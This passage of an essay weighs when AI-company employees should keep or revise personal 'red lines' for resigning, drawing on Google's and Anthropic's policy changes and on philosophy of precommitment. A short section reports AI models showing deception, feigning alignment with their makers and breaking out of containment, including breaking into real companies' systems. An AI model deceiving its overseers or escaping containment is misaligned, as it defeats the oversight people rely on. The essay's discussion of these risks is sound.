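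Military secrecy makes this problem much worse. Turner expects Google's model to run on the Pentagon's own secure computers, with no connection that would let Google see what people ask it. Nobody will tell the company if its AI helps to choose a target. He adds that even Anthropic doesn't know what part, if any, its model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A signer who planned to leave on learning that Google's AI had controlled a weapon might never find out, because Google's signing of the contract was the last event they could be sure of observing.

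A company can also do most of what an employee feared while stopping just short of the stated event. Hatfield-Dodds would leave if Anthropic abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not if the trust survived and did very little. A critic argued that this was already happening, because the trust had taken a long time to appoint directors and its trustees seemed to have much less influence in practice than on paper. Hatfield-Dodds denied that the company's leaders controlled the appointments, and thought it reasonable to take a few months to find the right person. The trust's formal role has since grown, as Anthropic gave it the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. If that role had shrunk instead, his published red line would not have been crossed unless Anthropic abolished the trust.

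Finally, the person who drew the line can reinterpret it. Someone could reasonably have held from the start that an amendment is not a violation, or that allowing a use is not supporting it. But the person decides what the line means only after an event has made one reading much more convenient. Outsiders can't tell whether Hatfield-Dodds would have given the same answer a year earlier. He could have settled the matter then by adding a sentence on whether the company would cross his line by withdrawing the promise, but few people think to ask that about a promise they expect the company to keep.

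### Lines in the wrong places

Hassabis objects more generally to drawing lines in advance. He once tried to negotiate a legal structure that would keep DeepMind's technology safe without anyone having to trust Google. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book that Turner quotes, he says that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that a written charter was unrealistic because years ahead of time "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He decided instead to build trust inside Google, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

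Anthropic's record gives him some support. In 2023 the company said it would strengthen a model's safeguards if the model reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later it concluded that this level did not justify stronger safeguards and should lead to further testing instead. It had also promised to run its tests every three months, but found that this rushed them and changed the interval to six months. One round of tests had finished three days late. An employee who had sworn to leave over any breach of the policy would have had to resign over that delay, which is presumably why Hatfield-Dodds wrote "severe or wilful".

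Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". By that standard, a promise to weigh benefits against harms is not a principle, because nobody can violate it. He also doubts that a seat at the table is any safer than a board, because the person who holds it faces the same crisis with less transparency, and with shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. Turner would have expected the Pentagon contract to contain at least one binding limit if the seat were worth as much as Hassabis believes.

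Hassabis's objection is stronger against red lines about what AI models can do than against those about what a company does. Nobody in 2018 could say which abilities would prove dangerous. But the ban on weapons work was no harder to understand in 2025 than in 2018, and Hassabis defended its removal by saying the world had become more dangerous. A participant in a forum debate about AI red lines drew a similar distinction, saying that a red line should describe something people must not do, rather than an event that must not happen.

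People can also make a line too lenient. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons whose *principal* purpose was to injure people. That is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, even on a military network, so Google could perhaps have signed the 2026 contract under the old principles. Someone who expects to misplace a line therefore has as much reason to add a soft line as to remove a hard one.

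If a company is correcting honest mistakes, we would expect it to tighten some promises and loosen others, and Anthropic did both. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and new duties in 2026. But most of its additions as of July 2026 concerned reporting and oversight, while the most important commitment it had removed was an obligation to stop. That pattern is a reason to examine each explanation closely, though it doesn't prove bad faith, because stopping is also the step that would hurt a company most to take alone.

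*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes checking how far standards have moved by asking AI companies to behave as if they had made their conditional promises several years ago. It imagines a list written in 2020 that would require a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deception, pretended to share its makers' goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done all of these things or come close, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and the companies have put them in place. The fact that some of these cases are only near misses is little reassurance, because a system that might be dangerous is already a reason to stop.

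Hassabis could point to the last item on that list, since software that carries out tasks by itself is now an ordinary product. A rule written in 2020 would have stopped its development long before it was useful, and most people would now say that this line was in the wrong place. Turner could point to the item about containment. In 2020, at least on this account, a break-out in a toy example seemed alarming enough to justify a pause. By the summer of 2026, models had broken into real companies' systems while development continued. Anyone who would once have stopped at the toy example should be able to explain what they have learned since that makes the real break-ins acceptable.

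The exercise is weak because nobody wrote this list in 2020. Its author already knew what AI systems had gone on to do and could choose conditions they had met. Another person might sincerely imagine a 2020 list in which none of the conditions had been met. Documents written at the time make a fairer test. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2025 can reread version 2.2 and ask whether they would have taken the job under version 3, and a Google employee can do the same with the 2018 principles.

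## Whether to keep a red line after changing one's mind

Eighteen months ago, a researcher at a frontier AI company wrote, "If the company cancels the outside safety tests it has promised for any new model, I will resign within three weeks." She gave a dated copy to her sister. Last week the company cancelled the tests for its latest model. She agrees that this crossed her line, but she now thinks she should stay because her managers seemed embarrassed and might listen next time, her team relies on her, and the next model will matter more. A large block of her shares also vests in two months, though she doesn't think that has influenced her.

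An employee who reaches her red line after changing her mind about it can either resign, which she now believes is a mistake, or stay, in which case she might as well never have written the line. *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (Hinchman, 2017) describes the general problem. Forming an intention seems to make it rational to follow through later, even for someone who would drop the intention if they reconsidered it. But it is hard to see why their view when the time comes to act shouldn't settle what is rational for them.

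A researcher who sincerely changes her mind may still have reason to keep her red line. The philosopher Richard Holton, summarising his paper *Rational Resolve* (2004), says that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and that these changes in belief are not always irrational. A researcher whose shares are about to vest would probably come to see staying as a good idea, whether or not it was.

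### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Jon Elster used the story in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, which means acting now to remove an option one expects to find tempting later. Merely deciding not to steer towards the Sirens would not count, because Ulysses could change his mind.

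An employee can rarely bind herself to a decision as Ulysses did. The researcher could have left a signed resignation letter with a lawyer, but she could also have asked for it back. A commitment she couldn't undo would have a different disadvantage, because it would hold even if she had a good reason to change her mind. If Ulysses had seen a rock ahead, his crew could not have heard his warning, because their ears were blocked with wax.

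In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that the earlier Ulysses told them what the later one would beg for and why they should ignore it. That gives them good reason to distrust him when he begs to go to the Sirens, but not when he warns of rocks ahead.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, questions whether people can form some of the intentions they would like to have. He imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the money will arrive in the morning whether or not they later drink the toxin. By the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not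 to. They know this tonight, so it seems they can't intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

A red line resembles the toxin if its only purpose is to deter. Suppose the researcher mainly hoped that her managers would keep the tests to avoid losing her. They have now cancelled the tests, so resigning can't deter them. If she had foreseen that she would then have no reason to leave, she could not have sincerely intended to, and the line would have been a bluff. Most resignations still achieve something after a breach, such as making outsiders aware of it. Anyone writing a line should therefore note what leaving would achieve once deterrence has failed, though this advice doesn't tell the researcher what to do now.

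The philosopher David Gauthier thought it could be rational to keep a commitment that one would now do better to break. His condition, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, is that keeping it must leave one's life going better than if one had made no commitment at all. Someone who could win a million dollars only by really committing to drink a toxin that causes a day's illness should therefore drink it, since the money and the illness together are better than neither.

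If her managers knew about the line and had kept the tests for two earlier models because of it, the commitment may already have done enough good to outweigh the harm of resigning now. In that case Gauthier's condition supports leaving. If nobody at work knew about the line, it has achieved nothing so far, and by her present estimate leaving would make things worse than if she had never written it, so the condition allows her to stay. But that estimate relies on the judgement she feared would shift, so a private line would lapse in the situation she wrote it for.

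In Kavka's story, someone suggests promising to drink the toxin and making that promise to a person who would never release them from it. The billionaire's contract rules this out, but *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who does something similar. He expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. When he inherits, he does ask. She believes that the man she promised is gone, so nobody can release her from the promise.

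If the researcher made her sister promise not to let her off, the sister has a similar reason to hold her to the deadline. But the nobleman was guarding against losing his ideals, whereas the researcher says her goals are the same and she has only changed her mind about how to achieve them. If that is true, his instruction doesn't clearly apply to her case. Her sister can't easily tell whether it is true, because someone whose ideals had faded might say the same thing.

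Parfit's view of personal identity also weakens the case's support for red lines. Parfit (1973) argued in *Later Selves and Moral Principles* that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that past commitments bind less as these connections weaken. So the more the researcher has changed, the more reason her sister has to refuse her, but the researcher also has less reason to treat the line as her own. After only eighteen months, neither effect should be large. A strict promise like the wife's also makes no allowance for learning. If the older nobleman had learned that peasants who receive land without tools or seed soon lose it, his wife would still have had to ignore him.

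### Reopening the question

Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to defeat the contrary inclinations they expect to have. Weakness of will means giving up a resolution unreasonably because of those inclinations. But giving one up can be reasonable. If someone resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one day, carrying on would be stubborn.

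Holton distinguishes *revising* a resolution (changing it) from *reconsidering* it (suspending it while deciding whether to change it). He thinks willpower works mainly by preventing reconsideration. People can remind themselves of a resolution and the reasons for it, but once they suspend it, they may be unable to resist temptation. He compares suspending a resolution to removing the bolts on a sluice to feel the force of the water.

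An example in his lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), shows why this need not be irrational. Someone is defending a ship against an attacker within a 30-degree arc. They could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but they need to prepare for other attacks, so they plan to fire a barrage across the whole arc. They can rationally carry out this plan without reconsidering it, even if a fresh calculation would favour the single missile. But if they did the calculation and concluded that the single missile was better, firing the barrage anyway would be irrational.

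On this view, the researcher should have started resigning the day the company cancelled the tests, without asking whether staying might be better. But she has already asked, and Holton accepts that once someone is reconsidering, the earlier resolution is only one consideration among many. He also thinks that refusing to reconsider has to come from deeply ingrained habit, and few people resign over a red line often enough to form one.

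Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, is more useful to someone who has already reopened the question. He imagines a person who likes wine with dinner but also likes to work afterwards, so they have a policy of drinking only one glass. During dinner, a second glass seems better "just this once". Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of an earlier policy, as long as the person trusts the way they formed it. But a clear present preference for something else usually overrides the presumption, and ignoring that preference would be "policy worship". The exception is when the person knows they would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it.

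The researcher can therefore ask how she will see her choice in two years. If she expects that she would regret staying and be glad to have left, she has a reason to leave even though staying looks better today.

Regret is a less reliable guide to decisions about a career than to decisions about a glass of wine. In other notes from the same course, Holton gives the example of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and is sure that whichever woman he is with is the one for him. He would do better to commit to either of them. But whether he later had regrets would depend on how contented he was, not on whom he chose. Similarly, if the researcher stays for two more years, she may get used to the company and be glad she stayed, for the same reasons that tempt her now. She may also never find out what the cancelled tests would have shown.

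*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes another approach, which is to treat one's earlier self as a person who disagrees. Suppose the researcher's earlier self, who favoured leaving, gets such questions right 70 percent of the time, while her present self, who favours staying and has shares about to vest, gets them right 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and she has nothing else to go on, leaving has a 61 percent chance of being right. If she has since learned enough to be right 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to 37 percent. On this approach she can leave without acting against her judgement, because her final judgement takes the disagreement into account. One weakness is that she has to choose the percentages herself.

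### Why bright lines hold better

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves. In his account, a reward loses much of its appeal with even a short delay, and loses it more slowly after that. A simple version divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Someone offered 6 units today or 10 tomorrow takes the 6, because tomorrow's 10 feels like 5. But if they face four such choices, two days apart, and believe they will decide all four the same way, the smaller rewards feel like 10.1 in total and the larger ones like 10.4, so they wait for the larger rewards.

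The person resists only because they see today's choice as a precedent. If they can call today an exception, they can take the 6 and still expect to behave well from tomorrow. A rule like "no alcohol on weekdays" leaves much less room for exceptions than "drink less." Ainslie and John Monterosso write in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that an intention has to be stable to prevail for long.

The researcher's line is fairly bright, because the company either cancelled the tests or didn't. If it did and she stays, she should expect to stay the next time too, so Ainslie's account gives her a reason to leave now if she wants her other lines to hold. The precedent matters less to someone with only one red line, who may never face another choice like this. Holton also points out that many smokers quit only after several attempts, so one failure doesn't mean the next attempt will fail.

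People can also misremember a precedent or explain it away. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) show in *Willpower and Personal Rules* that self-control suffers when people distort their memory of a lapse or their explanation of it. The researcher might later remember the line as covering only large models, or attribute her decision to an unusual month. Her sister's dated copy would correct her memory of the wording, but not the excuse about the month. A clear line is also just as hard to ignore if she drew it in the wrong place.

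### Expected excuses and unexpected facts

Holton holds that dropping a resolution isn't weakness of will if the person has become convinced that it rested on a false premise, provided that this conviction isn't a rationalisation prompted by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Whether the conviction is such a rationalisation should decide most cases in which someone has changed their mind about a red line.

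When the researcher wrote her red line, she could have predicted that managers would look embarrassed, that colleagues would need her and that the next model would seem more important. These are all her reasons for staying, and she decided that she should leave despite them. Unless she has since learned something about how much they matter, she has no new reason to revise the line, even if they now seem much more convincing.

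Suppose instead she learns that the company cancelled the tests because the testing firm had leaked an earlier model to criminals, and that a government institute will run the same tests before release. She had assumed that cancelling the tests would leave the model without an independent check, and she was wrong. She can stay without weakness of will, even if she is also pleased about the shares.

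A new fact doesn't justify dropping the line just because it surprises her. If the company promoted her to head of safety the day after the breach, she might never have imagined that particular offer, but she could have imagined that the company would offer her something. The promotion also doesn't get the model tested, and it is a new version of a temptation that she wrote the line to resist.

The decision is harder when someone has learned how much a familiar reason matters. The researcher knew that staying would give her some influence, but if she expected to win one argument in ten and has won three out of four, she has learned something important. Her case for staying is much stronger if she recorded those results before the breach. Her sister should be sceptical if the researcher discovered how influential she was only in the week after the tests were cancelled. The earlier checks for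 telling learning from drift also apply here.

### Rules for releasing oneself

The researcher is badly placed to apply this distinction to herself. She could presume that she will leave unless a named outsider is persuaded that she should stay. This is close to Bratman's presumption, except that someone else decides whether she has overcome it. Her sister would have the same role as the nobleman's wife, but would be allowed to release her for a good enough reason.

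How well an outsider's review works depends on how often people have a good new reason to stay. The table uses invented numbers for 100 researchers whose red lines have just been crossed. In the first column, 10 of them have learned something that makes staying the right choice, and in the second column, 30 have. Everyone with such a reason asks to stay, and so do half of the others. The outsider correctly judges four in five of the people who ask.

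| Rule | Right decisions if 10 have a good new reason | Right decisions if 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 90 | 70 |
| Do whatever now seems best | 55 | 65 |
| Leave unless the outsider is persuaded | 89 | 87 |

The outsider does no better than a rule with no exceptions when good new reasons are rare, but much better when they are more common. Doing whatever now seems best comes last in both columns. Only half of the people who ought to leave then do so, compared with 90 percent with the outsider. That is below the 66 percent follow-through that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier example.

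The table is based on the assumptions that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, that people obey the outsider, and that the outsider judges fairly well. How well the outsider judges will depend on what they hear. The researcher could give her sister a page that names the new fact, when she learned it and which assumption behind the line it disproves. If the sister is unsure or can't be reached, the presumption stands and the researcher leaves. Since the researcher chooses what goes on the page, the sister should also talk to someone who thinks the researcher should leave, perhaps a former colleague. If the new fact is confidential, a lawyer may have to take the sister's place.

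A second rule is to revise lines only when no breach is pending. The researcher might review hers every January, let any tightening take effect at once, and make any loosening wait three months. Without the delay, she could hear rumours that the company will cancel the tests and soften her line before it does. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change members of Congress make to their own pay until after the next House election.

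This second rule alone would be too rigid, because it would force the researcher to leave even after learning about the leak and the government tests. The two rules work better together. She can rewrite a line only at the January review, but her sister can release her from it at any time for a single breach, and the line still applies to the next model. The researcher can also write likely exceptions into the line, such as "unless another independent tester gets the same access", though only those she can foresee.

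If the sister refuses and the researcher still thinks she should stay, resigning need not be irrational if she also believes that her sister's judgement is more reliable than her own while the shares are about to vest. This is so even though it may look like Holton's irrational case, in which someone reconsiders, reaches a conclusion and then acts against it. She is more likely to accept that her sister's judgement is more reliable if she wrote this down when she wrote the line. Her sister should refuse on the reasons given so far, because the researcher can't name anything she has learned since writing the line that would get the model tested.
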